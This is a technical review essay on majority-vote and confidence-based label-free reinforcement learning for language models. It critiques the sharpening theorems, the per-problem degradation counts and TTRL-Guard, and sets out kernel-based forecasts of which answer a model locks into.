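The KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: multiply each response's probability under the reference model by e^(reward/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Under a majority-vote reward, responses with the majority answer gain a factor of e^(1/β) before the rescaling, and the rest gain nothing. If the majority answer starts with probability p, a full step to the solution takes it to:

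p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is the same as multiplying the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β).

Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.4, the right answer has 0.3, and various rare answers share the rest. With β = 1, each full step multiplies the wrong answer's odds by about 2.72:

| Full steps | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
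| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

### The theorem and its assumptions

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to one. The model keeps its original ways of reaching that answer, in their original proportions, and loses every response that ended in a different answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated that a majority-vote reward drives the leading answer's probability to one.

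The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises at every step. The first assumption already contains much of the conclusion. If the same answer wins every vote and keeps gaining probability, no other answer can replace it. So the theorem describes what happens if a mistake persists, without showing that it will.

He et al. defend the assumption by pointing out that, with enough rollouts, the vote almost always picks the most probable answer, and training then makes that answer even more probable. With few rollouts and top answers that are close in probability, a less probable answer can win by chance, as happened in 30% of runs in one example from Hwang et al.

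The second assumption is too weak as stated, because a probability could rise from 0.4 to 0.45, then to 0.475, and so on by ever smaller amounts, and never pass 0.5. The appendix proof uses a stronger version, in which every update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to the full-step solution.

That fraction also determines the speed. The theorem gives a convergence rate of e^(−1/β), which means that for β = 1 each step would leave about 37% of the remaining disagreement. The appendix makes clear that this exact rate requires full steps. If each update covers only a fraction η of the distance, the share left after a late step is about:

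1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the share of the disagreement left after each step approaches 94%, instead of 37% with full steps. Early steps leave more than this limit. In the example above, the three full steps leave 59%, 47% and 41% of the disagreement that remained before each one. The appendix uses the limit as an upper bound on the share left, when it is a lower bound, but the majority answer's probability still converges to one.

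Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculated the average update without assuming a stable majority. For a problem with two possible answers and three rollouts per vote, the average push on the log-odds of an answer with probability p is proportional to:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This value is negative below one half and positive above it, so on average training makes whichever answer currently leads more likely. The value also shrinks as that answer nears certainty, from 0.072 at p = 0.9 to about 0.010 at p = 0.99. Ordinary updates of this kind would therefore cover a shrinking fraction of the remaining distance, which violates the appendix's stronger assumption. The leading answer would still approach certainty, but more slowly than the theorem implies.

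### Why the reference model matters

The table also assumes that the current model replaces the reference model at every step. He and colleagues write the penalty with a fixed reference but make this replacement in their derivation. With a fixed reference, the solution would be 0.64 every time, and the example would stop changing after one full step. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the restoring force in a similar simplified model, where the penalty pulls the log-odds back in proportion to their distance from the reference.

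But a fixed reference would offer little protection at the settings people use. β would have to be above about 2.5 to keep the wrong answer's probability below one half in the example. When He and colleagues included a penalty in their training runs, they set β to 0.005. The full-step factor is then e^200, so the wrong answer's probability would stop rising only when it was almost 1. Their default runs had no penalty, and the moving reference is the more realistic model for those.

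GRPO can remove the stopping point at 0.64, because it divides by the standard deviation, which widens the gap between the rewards as the model's answers converge. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, repeated full steps would raise the wrong answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.84, 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that under GRPO with a fixed reference, a success probability of one is almost always a possible stopping point. The paper analyses training towards a fixed target, and the same algebra applies to a wrong pseudo-label that never changes.

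### Four problems with a very large vote

He and colleagues tested the theorem on four randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, training on each one separately for 50 steps with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the rollouts grew as follows:

| Problem | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 | Step 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 146 | 12.7% | 39.4% | 91.1% | 99.8% |
| 187 | 6.6% | 18.5% | 79.9% | 99.0% |
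| 262 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| 122 | 11.3% | 33.9% | 84.3% | 98.5% |

On every problem, an answer that began with less than a sixth of the rollouts ended up with all of them. From step 20 on, the remaining disagreement halved about every five to nine steps. This is close to the geometric convergence in the theorem and doesn't show the slowdown that Ding's formula would suggest.

The test is less informative about whether the majority stays the same in normal training, because 1,024 rollouts remove most of the luck from the vote. He and colleagues usually used eight, which they consider reasonably stable. But an answer with a probability of 12.7%, like the leading one on problem 146, would get no votes in about a third of eight-rollout samples. Early in such a run, the pseudo-label could change many times before one answer took a clear lead.

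They also tested many problems at once, sampling eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and then making 1,024 updates with the pseudo-labels kept fixed and no further sampling. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, and they take this as confirmation that training can reach the full-step solution. However, accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC dropped to zero. Sharpening each problem separately would not cause this, because a model that always gave its initial majority answers would still get some AMC problems right. The model seems to have collapsed across questions, which a theorem about one question can't explain.

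### Twenty-five problems, one at a time

The larger single-problem experiment used 25 random problems from MATH-500. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately for 100 passes, with eight rollouts per pass. They tracked the model's greedy answer, produced by choosing the most probable token at each step.

This experiment used trajectory-level entropy as the reward instead of the majority vote. Despite its name, this is the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, so a response gets a higher reward when the model was more confident in its tokens on average. The final answer does not directly affect the reward. The results are therefore indirect evidence about voting.

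On 22 of the 25 problems, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. On the other three, it switched: two from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. With so few problems, the 12% switching rate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 31%. He and colleagues describe four patterns, which these problems illustrate:

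| Problem | Greedy answer at the start | Rollout with the highest reward | Greedy answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | Right | Right throughout | Right, with more confidence |
| 222 | Wrong | Almost always wrong | Wrong, with more confidence |
| 76 | Wrong | Usually right | Right |
| 420 | Right | Alternately right and wrong | Wrong |

In the apparent correction on Problem 76, training brought the model's greedy answer into line with its most confident complete responses. The greedy answer was wrong at first, but those responses were already usually right, and the reward favoured right responses for most of the run.

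The same thing can happen with a vote. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways. The first has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to 12, while the other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to 15. The greedy answer is 12 because the first opening is the most probable, but 60% of the rollouts end at 15. If 15 is right, majority-vote training would correct the greedy answer without changing the majority. A corrected greedy answer therefore doesn't prove that training corrected a wrong majority.

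Problem 420 is harder to interpret. He and colleagues think the inconsistent reward gradually made the model less likely to give the right answer. Their curves are compatible with that, but one problem can't show how often this happens or how much of the change was due to chance.

### What carries over from confidence to voting

Both rewards come from the model's own probabilities and tend to make a preferred response more probable, which strengthens the preference. He et al. put them in one mathematical framework and argue that, under rewards of this type, a more probable response never scores lower than a less probable one.

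The confidence reward in the 25-problem experiment can favour an answer that would lose a vote, because it averages over the length of the response. A 10-token response with a probability of 90% for each token has a total probability of 35%. A 100-token response with 98% for each token has a total probability of 13%, but it gets the higher reward.

Majority voting gives every response with the majority answer the same reward, so in the theorem the model can keep several ways of solving the problem. The confidence reward also distinguishes between responses that share an answer. If two responses are equally long and one is twice as probable as the other, a full step makes it more than twice as probable, even if both are right.

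The general tendency probably carries over to majority voting, especially since the four-problem test found it with an actual vote. The 22-to-3 split and the results for particular problems may not carry over, because voting depends on the answer most rollouts share, while He and colleagues tracked the most confident rollout.

### Wrong training problems that helped others

In another experiment, He and colleagues chose six MATH-500 problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong. They trained the model separately on each, with the same confidence reward and settings, and tested it on two other problems, 76 and 131. Label accuracy, which here means how often the highest-reward rollout was right because there was no vote, stayed low on the training problems. Yet in all six runs, the greedy answers to both test problems went from wrong to right.

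This result is less surprising given the choice of test problems. Problems 76 and 131 are the two that the model corrected when it trained on them directly in the 25-problem experiment. Its most confident responses to both were already usually right, so they needed only a little sharpening. The result shows that training on a wrong answer to one problem can help with another, but two such favourable problems are weak evidence of how often it does, or how often it turns a right answer wrong.

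Work on single training examples makes the effect more believable. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training a model for 10 steps to be more confident on one unlabelled example improved its general performance. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a training signal that ignored the answer also improved performance. The same paper compares different labels for one problem whose correct answer is 12.7. Training on the wrong label 4, which the model could learn to give, can leave it worse off than training on 9292725, which it would never guess. Some of the benefit therefore seems not to depend on the label, but learning a plausible wrong answer can reduce that benefit.

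This suggests how the two findings from He and colleagues fit together. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, an update that makes it more likely to repeat a particular answer to the training problem might also make it more decisive in general, or better at finishing with a readable answer. The model then repeats its mistake more often on the training problem, where the reward favours a wrong answer, but the same change can lead it to give the right answer on problems where it already leans towards that answer. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the model gains from a match between its confidence and correctness that extends beyond the training problem.

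Ding's theory models this mechanism explicitly. It measures how much making a model more certain of its preferred answer to one problem also makes it more certain of its preferred answers to others. If this coupling is strong, a single update can make the model more certain of a wrong answer to one problem and a right answer to another. Ding tested the theory in simulations and in a small Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) that compared sums of digits, so the mechanism is plausible but unproven for language models.

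Sharpening alone would leave the majority answer to each test problem unchanged. Wilson and colleagues saw wrong majority answers become correct, but they attribute this to errors canceling across a large batch, which can't happen in a run on a single problem. After training on 32 problems, most of which had wrong majority answers, He and colleagues also saw gains on other benchmarks, even though the model ended up with a wrong majority answer on all 32.

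## Following each problem through a training run

Training on a single problem shows how the votes on that problem affect the model's answers to it, but label-free training normally covers a whole set of problems that all change the same parameters. In *When the Majority Votes Wrong*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked every problem through such runs. They found that far more problems went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and concluded that the gains in average accuracy are largely an "illusion of learning". These counts are hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores from the same experiments.

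Lin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B separately on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500. As in TTRL, they used the majority answer from 64 rollouts as the label for each problem and used 32 of those rollouts in the update. They trained for 60 passes over each AIME exam and 30 over AMC and MATH-500, with eight problems per batch and no KL penalty.

### Six possible outcomes

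For each problem, they measured the fraction of responses that were correct. They call this label accuracy, although it describes the responses to one problem and not the pseudo-labels across problems. A problem's starting accuracy is the mean over the first three checkpoints (the points in a run at which they took measurements), and its final accuracy is the mean over the last five. The two numbers decide which of six outcomes the problem falls under:

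| Outcome | Starting accuracy | Final accuracy | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | At least 70% | At least 60% | 44.5% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points lower | 21.6% |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% | 0.7% |
| Marginally degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points lower | 2.8% |
| Marginally stable | 15% to 70% | At most 15 points lower, or higher | 4.2% |
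| Wrong throughout | Below 15% | Below 50% | 26.2% |

The categories that Lin and colleagues meant to divide up the problems overlap and leave a gap. A problem that falls from 90% to 65% counts as both degraded and right throughout, and one that falls from 75% to 57% fits no category.

The thresholds are stricter for gains than for losses. A problem that drops from 50% to 29% counts as degraded, but one that climbs from 20% to 100% is only "marginally stable", because a problem must start near 0% to count as learned. Lin and colleagues report that degraded problems outnumber learned ones 31 to 1, but that ratio compares a broad category with a narrow one.

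### One model accounts for most of the damage

The overall shares combine the three models' results on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. MATH-500 has 500 problems and AIME 2025 has 30, so MATH-500 supplies 94% of the cases. Converting the percentages back into numbers of problems shows how unevenly the damage is spread:

| Model and benchmark | Degraded | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 269 (53.8%) | 1 (0.2%) |
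| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 69 (13.8%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 4 (0.8%) | 2 (0.4%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AMC | 10 (12.0%) | 1 (1.2%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1 (3.3%) | 1 (3.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AMC | 1 (1.2%) | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2025 | 1 (3.3%) | 0 |

Llama on MATH-500 contributes nearly four fifths of the degraded problems behind the 21.6% figure. Without it, the degraded share would be about 7%, and the ratio of degraded to learned problems would be roughly 7 to 1. On the smaller benchmarks, most of the differences are only one or two problems.

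Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between the model and the benchmark. Llama solved almost nothing on AIME 2025, so it had almost no correct answers to lose. Qwen3-4B already solved about three quarters of MATH-500 reliably at the first checkpoints, and majority voting mostly rewarded its correct answers. The worst losses came between these extremes, where Llama could solve many problems but also produce plausible wrong answers.

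### More than half the problems degrade, yet accuracy rises

Llama's pass@1 on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% in the run that made it worse at 269 of the 500 problems. Lin and colleagues say average accuracy hides these losses because the model gets better at problems it can already solve. This is possible in principle, since an average can rise despite losses on many problems if the gains on the others are large enough.

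In this run, however, there was almost nowhere for such gains to occur. Only 14 problems were right throughout. Even if all of them had gone from 70% to 100%, the average would have risen by less than one point. Lin and colleagues also report the mean change in accuracy for each outcome, so we can add up the effect on the average:

| Outcome for Llama on MATH-500 | Share of problems | Mean change in points | Effect on the average in points |
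|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 53.8% | −63 | −33.9 |
| Marginally degraded | 6.4% | −31 | −2.0 |
| Right throughout | 2.8% | −4 | −0.1 |
| Learned | 0.2% | +76 | +0.2 |
| Marginally stable | 0.4% | −5 | 0.0 |
| Wrong throughout | 36.4% | 0 | 0.0 |

By this count, average accuracy fell by about 36 points, while the reported pass@1 rose by about eight. The category limits and mean changes together imply that the final average was at most about 31%, far below the reported 52.1%. The figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct conflict in the same way, but by less. Its problem counts imply a loss of about nine points on MATH-500, but its pass@1 rose from 77.2% to 81.0%.

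The two measures are collected differently. Pass@1 comes from four responses per problem in periodic tests on the whole benchmark, while Lin and colleagues describe label accuracy as a statistic collected batch by batch. Sampling noise could misclassify some problems, but it could not produce a gap of this size across 500 of them. A late fall from a high peak could explain the gap if the reported pass@1 were the best score of the run, but Lin and colleagues describe Llama's pass@1 as apparently stable even with 54% of the problems degraded. Perhaps the program that checked answers during training rejected correct ones in an unfamiliar form, so that a problem seemed to degrade when the model settled on that form. This is only a guess, and Lin and colleagues don't reconcile the figures.

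Other experiments suggest that the rise in pass@1 is real. Zuo and colleagues trained the same Llama model on MATH-500 for 10 passes instead of 30 and raised its pass@1 from 43.9% to 61.6%. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, trained the model by majority vote on the separate MATH training set, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 42.7% to 52.6%. The model scored lower after 30 passes than after 10, which may mean that longer training did some harm, though the two runs also differed in other settings.

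Pan and colleagues also tracked the labels while training the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The fraction of correct pseudo-labels stayed around 70%, while reward accuracy fell from about 95% to about 80%. All the wrong rewards come from the mislabelled 30% of problems, so the share of rollouts on those problems that gave either the wrong majority answer or the correct answer must have grown from about a sixth to about two thirds. The model seems to have become more confident in its existing mistakes, with no large net movement from right to wrong. But it made only two passes over the training set, so this run is weak evidence of what 30 passes would do.

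### Is the learning an illusion?

Lin and colleagues make a good case that very few problems went from almost never solved to usually solved. That agrees with the sharpening theorem from the single-problem experiments, in which training reinforces the answer that is already most common. The rest of the improvement is still useful, since a model that used to solve a problem 40% of the time may now solve it every time.

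Their own data also give little support to the idea that the gains came from problems the models got right throughout. On MATH-500, mean accuracy on these problems fell by four points for Llama and two for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Some of the improvement probably came too early for this method to record. On AIME 2025, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had four problems that were right throughout, so each started at 70% accuracy or higher, and one degraded problem that started at 50% or higher. These five alone put the average starting accuracy at 11% or more, but the untrained model scored only 6.4%, so the model had apparently improved by the first three checkpoints. Any problem it learned to solve by then would have a high starting accuracy and could not count as learned.

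Sharpening can't explain all the gains in other experiments either. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, both single-response accuracy and majority-vote accuracy over 16 responses kept rising. Sharpening alone would have left majority-vote accuracy flat.

"Illusion of learning" is therefore a stronger description than the evidence supports. The results suggest that majority-vote training rarely taught these models to solve problems they could almost never solve before, and that it may have left the weakest model unable to solve many problems it previously could. The size of the second effect remains uncertain until someone explains the conflict with pass@1.

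### The extinction window

To find out when the losses happened, Lin and colleagues took all the problems that degraded or stayed wrong throughout and measured how often the correct answer won the vote at each stage of training. For Llama on MATH-500, it won about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none by the final third. They call the period in which the correct answer can still win the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". It covered roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ended earlier on the AIME exams.

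Part of this fall comes from how they chose the problems. Degraded problems by definition start with high accuracy and end with lower accuracy, so a group with many of them will show a decline. The 58% also doesn't mean that right and wrong answers were evenly matched on a typical problem. The group contained 269 degraded problems and 182 that were wrong throughout. If the correct answer won every early vote on the degraded problems and none on the others, it would win 60% of the votes overall, close to the observed figure.

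This makes the losses harder to explain. On a degraded problem, the correct answer started with at least half the responses, so it was normally the majority answer and training should have reinforced it. Lin and colleagues describe a different case, in which a correct answer survives for a while as a minority until a wrong majority suppresses it. The degraded problems lost 63 points on average, so their mean starting accuracy was at least 63%. At that accuracy, the correct answer would lose a 64-response vote less than 2% of the time, even if all the wrong responses gave the same answer.

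Bad luck in the votes can't explain 269 such reversals. If they are real, updates for other problems probably caused most of them by changing the shared parameters. Lin and colleagues similarly suggest that pressure from hard problems may erode performance on easier ones. If so, the degradation is more like a collapse across questions than a model locking in its initial mistake on a single question.

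Their claim that recovery is unlikely after a wrong answer takes over is better supported. Hwang and colleagues, whose theory gives the probability that each answer wins, continued training for 300 steps on some of their question sets. In those sets, 1,792 questions had an answer that had passed their 95% threshold, and no other answer overtook it. Their questions were multiple-choice with single-token answers, so the result might not hold for longer solutions. Lin and colleagues put the point of no return much lower, at half the rollouts. Their degraded problems are evidence against such a low threshold, because the correct answer had at least half the responses and still lost.

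### Why the flip rate falls first

The flip rate measures how often the majority answer changes. An experimenter can compute it without an answer key, which they would need to measure how often the correct answer wins. Across a set of problems, the flip rate is the fraction whose majority answer differs from the one in the previous vote. For a single problem, Lin and colleagues use the fraction of recent steps, normally the last five, in which the pseudo-label changed.

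The flip rate usually rose early in training, while the votes were still close, and then fell before pass@1 visibly dropped, so it can give early warning. For example, suppose a wrong answer has a 45% probability, the correct one has 40%, and rare answers share the rest. The correct answer wins about a third of 64-response votes, so the winner changes between consecutive votes about 44% of the time. If training moves the wrong answer to 60% and the correct one to 25%, the winner will change well under 1% of the time. A single response still has a 25% chance of being correct at that point, so most of the fall in accuracy is yet to come.

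Llama's results on MATH-500 fit this account. On the failing problems, the correct answer received 41.1% of the votes while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% after the flip rate fell.

Like the vote counts, though, a falling flip rate can't show whether the winning answer is right. If the majority gave the same wrong answer from the first vote onward, the problem's flip rate would be low throughout.

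### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to build TTRL-Guard, a version of TTRL with three interventions. Two act while the votes are unstable, and the third acts after one answer dominates them.

The first reduces the weight of a problem whose pseudo-label keeps changing. The weight is one minus half the flip rate, so a problem whose label changed in two of the last five steps gets a weight of 0.8. If the majority share is also above 60%, the weight drops to 0.56. Problems that have always had the same dominant answer get a smaller cut, because they may have been wrong from the start. Lin and colleagues call this reward scaling. Under GRPO, multiplying all the rewards for a problem by the same number has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The method can still work because their full training objective also applies the weight to the problem's contribution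 to the update.

The second intervention protects minority answers. When the flip rate exceeds 0.3, any losing answer with at least eight of the 32 rollouts gets a small reward in a separate part of the objective. This may keep the model producing a correct answer for longer, but it also protects popular wrong answers and doesn't help a correct answer with fewer than eight rollouts.

The third skips 70% of the updates on problems that were once contested but now have a majority share above one half, with a limit on how many problems it can skip at each step. It has no way to check whether the majority answer is correct. Skipping an update on a correct answer does little harm if the model already gives that answer nearly every time, and it saves computation. The complete method made each training step 29% faster for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct but 4% slower for Llama.

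Lin and colleagues tested each intervention alone and all three together. Averaged over the four benchmarks, pass@1 was:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3% | 36.3% | 19.3% |
| Majority vote | 24.1% | 42.3% | 57.6% |
| With reward scaling | 27.1% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| With minority protection | 27.6% | 44.1% | 59.5% |
| With skipped updates | 26.8% | 43.6% | 59.0% |
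| With all three | 29.2% | 45.5% | 59.7% |

Every intervention helped on average, and the combination did best for all three models. The gains were modest and overlapped substantially. For Qwen3-4B, minority protection alone produced nearly all of the combination's improvement. Lin and colleagues call reward scaling the most important component for Llama, but minority protection has a slightly higher average in their results.

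The most prominent figure reported for TTRL-Guard is a 54% relative improvement over TTRL on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's pass@1 was 15.6% with TTRL's plain majority voting and 24.1% with TTRL-Guard. The difference is 8.5 percentage points, or fewer than three problems out of 30.

Lin and colleagues also report that, for Llama on MATH-500 only, TTRL-Guard cut the share of degraded problems, including marginally degraded ones, from 60.2% to 28.0%. In the same comparison, the number of problems that were right throughout rose from 14 to 160. Pass@1 rose only from 52.1% to 57.3%, or about 26 problems, so the change again looks much larger in the problem counts than in the accuracy scores. SCOPE, a rival method they also tested, had a higher pass@1 of 61.7%, which they say it achieved while widening the gap between harm and benefit. If they are right, reducing the number of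 degraded problems is not a reliable way to maximise accuracy.

Lin and colleagues expect TTRL-Guard to work best when the model's initial pass@1 is roughly 30% to 70%. A weaker model produces too few correct answers to protect, and a stronger one has few problems at risk. Llama on MATH-500 is within this range, at 43.9%, but the 54% improvement came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AIME 2025, which started at only 6.4%. Qwen3-4B started within the range on MATH-500, at 52.9%, but had only four degraded problems to rescue, so initial accuracy isn't a sufficient guide. Lin and colleagues also say that the best settings vary between datasets. The training needs no answer key, but choosing those settings, or checking whether a model is in the useful range, would require some questions with known answers.

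## Predicting which answer wins before training

The flip rate can signal lock-in only after training has begun. Hwang and colleagues forecast, before training starts, which answer each question will lock into. They treat a question as a race between its possible answers. When two answers start close together, chance in the early votes can decide which one wins, so the forecast has to be a probability. Earlier theories didn't supply one. *Rate or Fate?*, for example, describes training on noisy rewards as a smooth, deterministic process. Bad responses die out if the reward goes to good responses more often than to bad ones, and they take over if the reverse is true.

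### The race between answers

The model applies to a question with a fixed list of possible answers. Each answer has a logit, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that logit. The gap between two answers' logits is therefore the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the most likely answer has a probability of 30% and the second most likely has 29%, the gap is ln(30/29), or about 0.034.

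Each training step samples G answers, counts the votes and breaks ties at random. As in the earlier example of eight rollouts, each answer's logit then changes by the answer's share of the votes times its advantage, here multiplied by a step size η. The steps repeat until one answer reaches a probability of 0.95 and is considered locked in.

For two close leaders, they prove that the runner-up's chance of winning approaches a simple formula as the step size shrinks:

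P(runner-up wins) = Q(gap / (σ√η))

Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. It is 50% at x = 0, about 16% at x = 1 and about 2% at x = 2. The denominator, σ√η, measures how much random noise the votes add to the gap over the whole race. The runner-up wins if this noise exceeds the leader's head start. The constant σ depends on the number of votes and the starting probabilities, so a program can calculate it before training.

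The paper's example is a question with ten options, two of which start nearly tied for the lead. With eight votes per step and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the runs, as the formula predicts. This win rate implies a starting gap of about 0.035, or roughly 30% against 29%. If only these two answers received votes, a 5–3 vote for the runner-up would reduce the gap by 0.0094, so four such votes in a row would put it ahead.

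### Why the early votes matter most

Because of the rich-get-richer effect, a small gap grows on average in proportion to its size. Later training therefore multiplies the effect of an early vote, so a vote cast after the gap has doubled has half as much influence on the outcome as one cast at the start.

With two answers and eight votes per step, the gap grows by a factor of about e^(0.41ηk) over k steps. At η = 0.02 it doubles in about 85 steps, and by then three quarters of the variance that decides which answer wins has already accumulated. Lock-in takes much longer, since going from a typical early gap of 0.07 to 2.94 (95% against 5%) would take more than 450 steps even if growth never slowed. In the ten-option example, Hwang and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs, and in 90% of them the leading answer changed for the last time long before the median run reached lock-in.

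The square root in the formula comes from the way independent votes add up. Dividing η by four makes each vote a quarter as strong, but four times as many votes now fit into the time that the gap needs to double. Since independent votes partly cancel, four times as many produce only twice the noise, and twice a quarter is a half. Smaller steps therefore help the leader, and so do more votes per step. For a question with two answers that start at 52% and 48%, the formula gives these chances of an upset:

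| Votes per step | Runner-up wins, η = 0.1 | Runner-up wins, η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 11% |
| 8 | 30% | 5% |
| 16 | 26% | 2% |
| 32 | 22% | 0.8% |

At the same step size, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the runner-up somewhat more likely to win. With eight votes and η = 0.1, its chance would be 35% instead of 30%.

An answer well behind the two leaders almost never wins in this version of the model, even if the trailing answers are more likely in total. The leader gains on every other answer on average, and smaller steps reduce the noise but not the distance a trailing answer has to make up. Hwang and colleagues simulated 240,000 races in which two leaders started at about 20% each and six other answers at about 10% each, and none of the six won. If three or more answers are nearly tied for first, each has a real chance, and an extended version of the formula gives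 the odds.

Sampling noise can have this effect even when the reward doesn't come from a vote. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) describes an experiment with two ways of reasoning that started out equally likely and always earned the same reward. Sampling alone made one more likely than the other, usually faster with smaller groups. In a related experiment, 92% of 900 runs reached a point within 1,000 steps where one way of reasoning appeared less than once per group on average. Its probability then typically fell towards zero.

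### How shared parameters change the odds

So far, we have treated each answer's logit as a separate parameter. In a neural network, all the logits depend on the same parameters, so an update that lowers one answer's logit also changes the others. The kernel K is a matrix with a row and a column for each answer, and each entry gives how much an update to one answer's logit changes another's. It equals JJᵀ, where J contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every parameter. One training step changes the logits by the learning rate times K times the update from the vote.

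The kernel can change during training, but a fixed one is often a reasonable approximation. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on 14 language tasks in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* and found that the approximation often works when the task is framed as predicting a missing word.

With a kernel, updates to the trailing answers also shift the gap between the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues call this spillover, and it has two sources. When a trailing answer loses votes, it pulls down the leader to which the kernel ties it more closely. The two leaders also usually gain at the expense of the rest, and the one whose logit responds more strongly to its own updates gains more. Together these effects add a shift, B, to the gap in the formula:

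P(runner-up wins) = Q((gap + B) / (σ√η))

They work through an example with three answers, two of which start at 40% and one at 20%. The average vote favours the two leaders equally, but this kernel raises the second answer's logit three times as much as the first's. B is about −0.083. With eight votes per step and η = 0.01, the two formulas give very different odds for nearby starting points:

| First, second and third answer at the start | Second wins, separate logits | Second wins, with this kernel |
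|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 50% | 96% |
| 41%, 39%, 20% | 14% | 76% |
| 42%, 38%, 20% | 2% | 36% |
| 43%, 37%, 20% | under 0.1% | 8% |

In the second row, the first answer starts as the most likely but will probably lose. It would need a lead of about 41.7% to 38.3% for an even chance of winning. Smaller steps wouldn't help, because they reduce the noise but not the spillover. With very small steps, the second answer would win almost every time when the first starts at 41% and the second at 39%.

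Hwang and colleagues also tested a simpler law, which reduces the kernel to a single overall scale, leaves out B, and always makes the initial leader the favourite. In the experiments with their smaller Qwen model, the leader lost far more often than vote noise alone would allow. The simpler law could match the results only with a step size inflated by a factor of 12 to 40, depending on the number of votes per step. Because noise depends on the square root of the step size, this amounts to treating the votes as about 3.5 to 6 times noisier than they were. The extra noise makes up for a shift that differs from question to question.

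### The forecasts on MMLU-Pro

For the main test, Hwang and colleagues selected 500 MMLU-Pro questions for each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They left out questions on which the model already gave one letter a probability of 0.95 or more, and chose the rest to cover a range of gaps, so the rate of upsets in this sample doesn't estimate the rate on the whole benchmark. Each prompt ended just before the answer letter, so the model had to answer with a single token. They trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. In most runs, they trained the model on a single question.

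Before training, the researchers measured the kernel for each question and simulated the race 2,000 times, keeping the kernel at its starting value. They fixed the forecasts, statistical tests and code in advance, but revised the plan once. They had planned to test only the simpler law, and added tests of the kernel simulation after that law failed in an initial set of runs with the smaller Qwen model. The added tests used only later runs with other learning rates or numbers of votes, so the revision does little to weaken them.

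They compared the simulation with a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. The regression used the starting gap, the largest probability and the entropy of the starting probabilities to predict whether the leader would win. It had an advantage because it learned from the results of other questions, while the simulation used no results. They fitted the regression to half of the questions, scored it on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

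The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the leader wins and 0 if it loses. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The scores below exclude runs whose outcome was more than 99% certain according to the simulation.

| Model | Runs | Kernel simulation | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
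| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2,002 | 0.149 | 0.224 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 917 | 0.143 | 0.227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 418 | 0.117 | 0.183 |

On the two small models, the regression did only slightly better than always forecasting 50%, so the starting probabilities do little to predict which answer wins a close race. Most of the useful information came from the kernel. The simulation also beat the regression when Hwang and colleagues changed the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) or divided the advantages by their standard deviation, as GRPO does.

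The formula with the shift B was nearly as accurate as the simulation and took about a quarter of a second per run. On the runs the formula covers, it scored 0.146 for the smaller Qwen model, the simulation scored 0.144, and the simpler law scored 0.243. For Llama, the simpler law scored 0.269, which is worse than always forecasting 50%.

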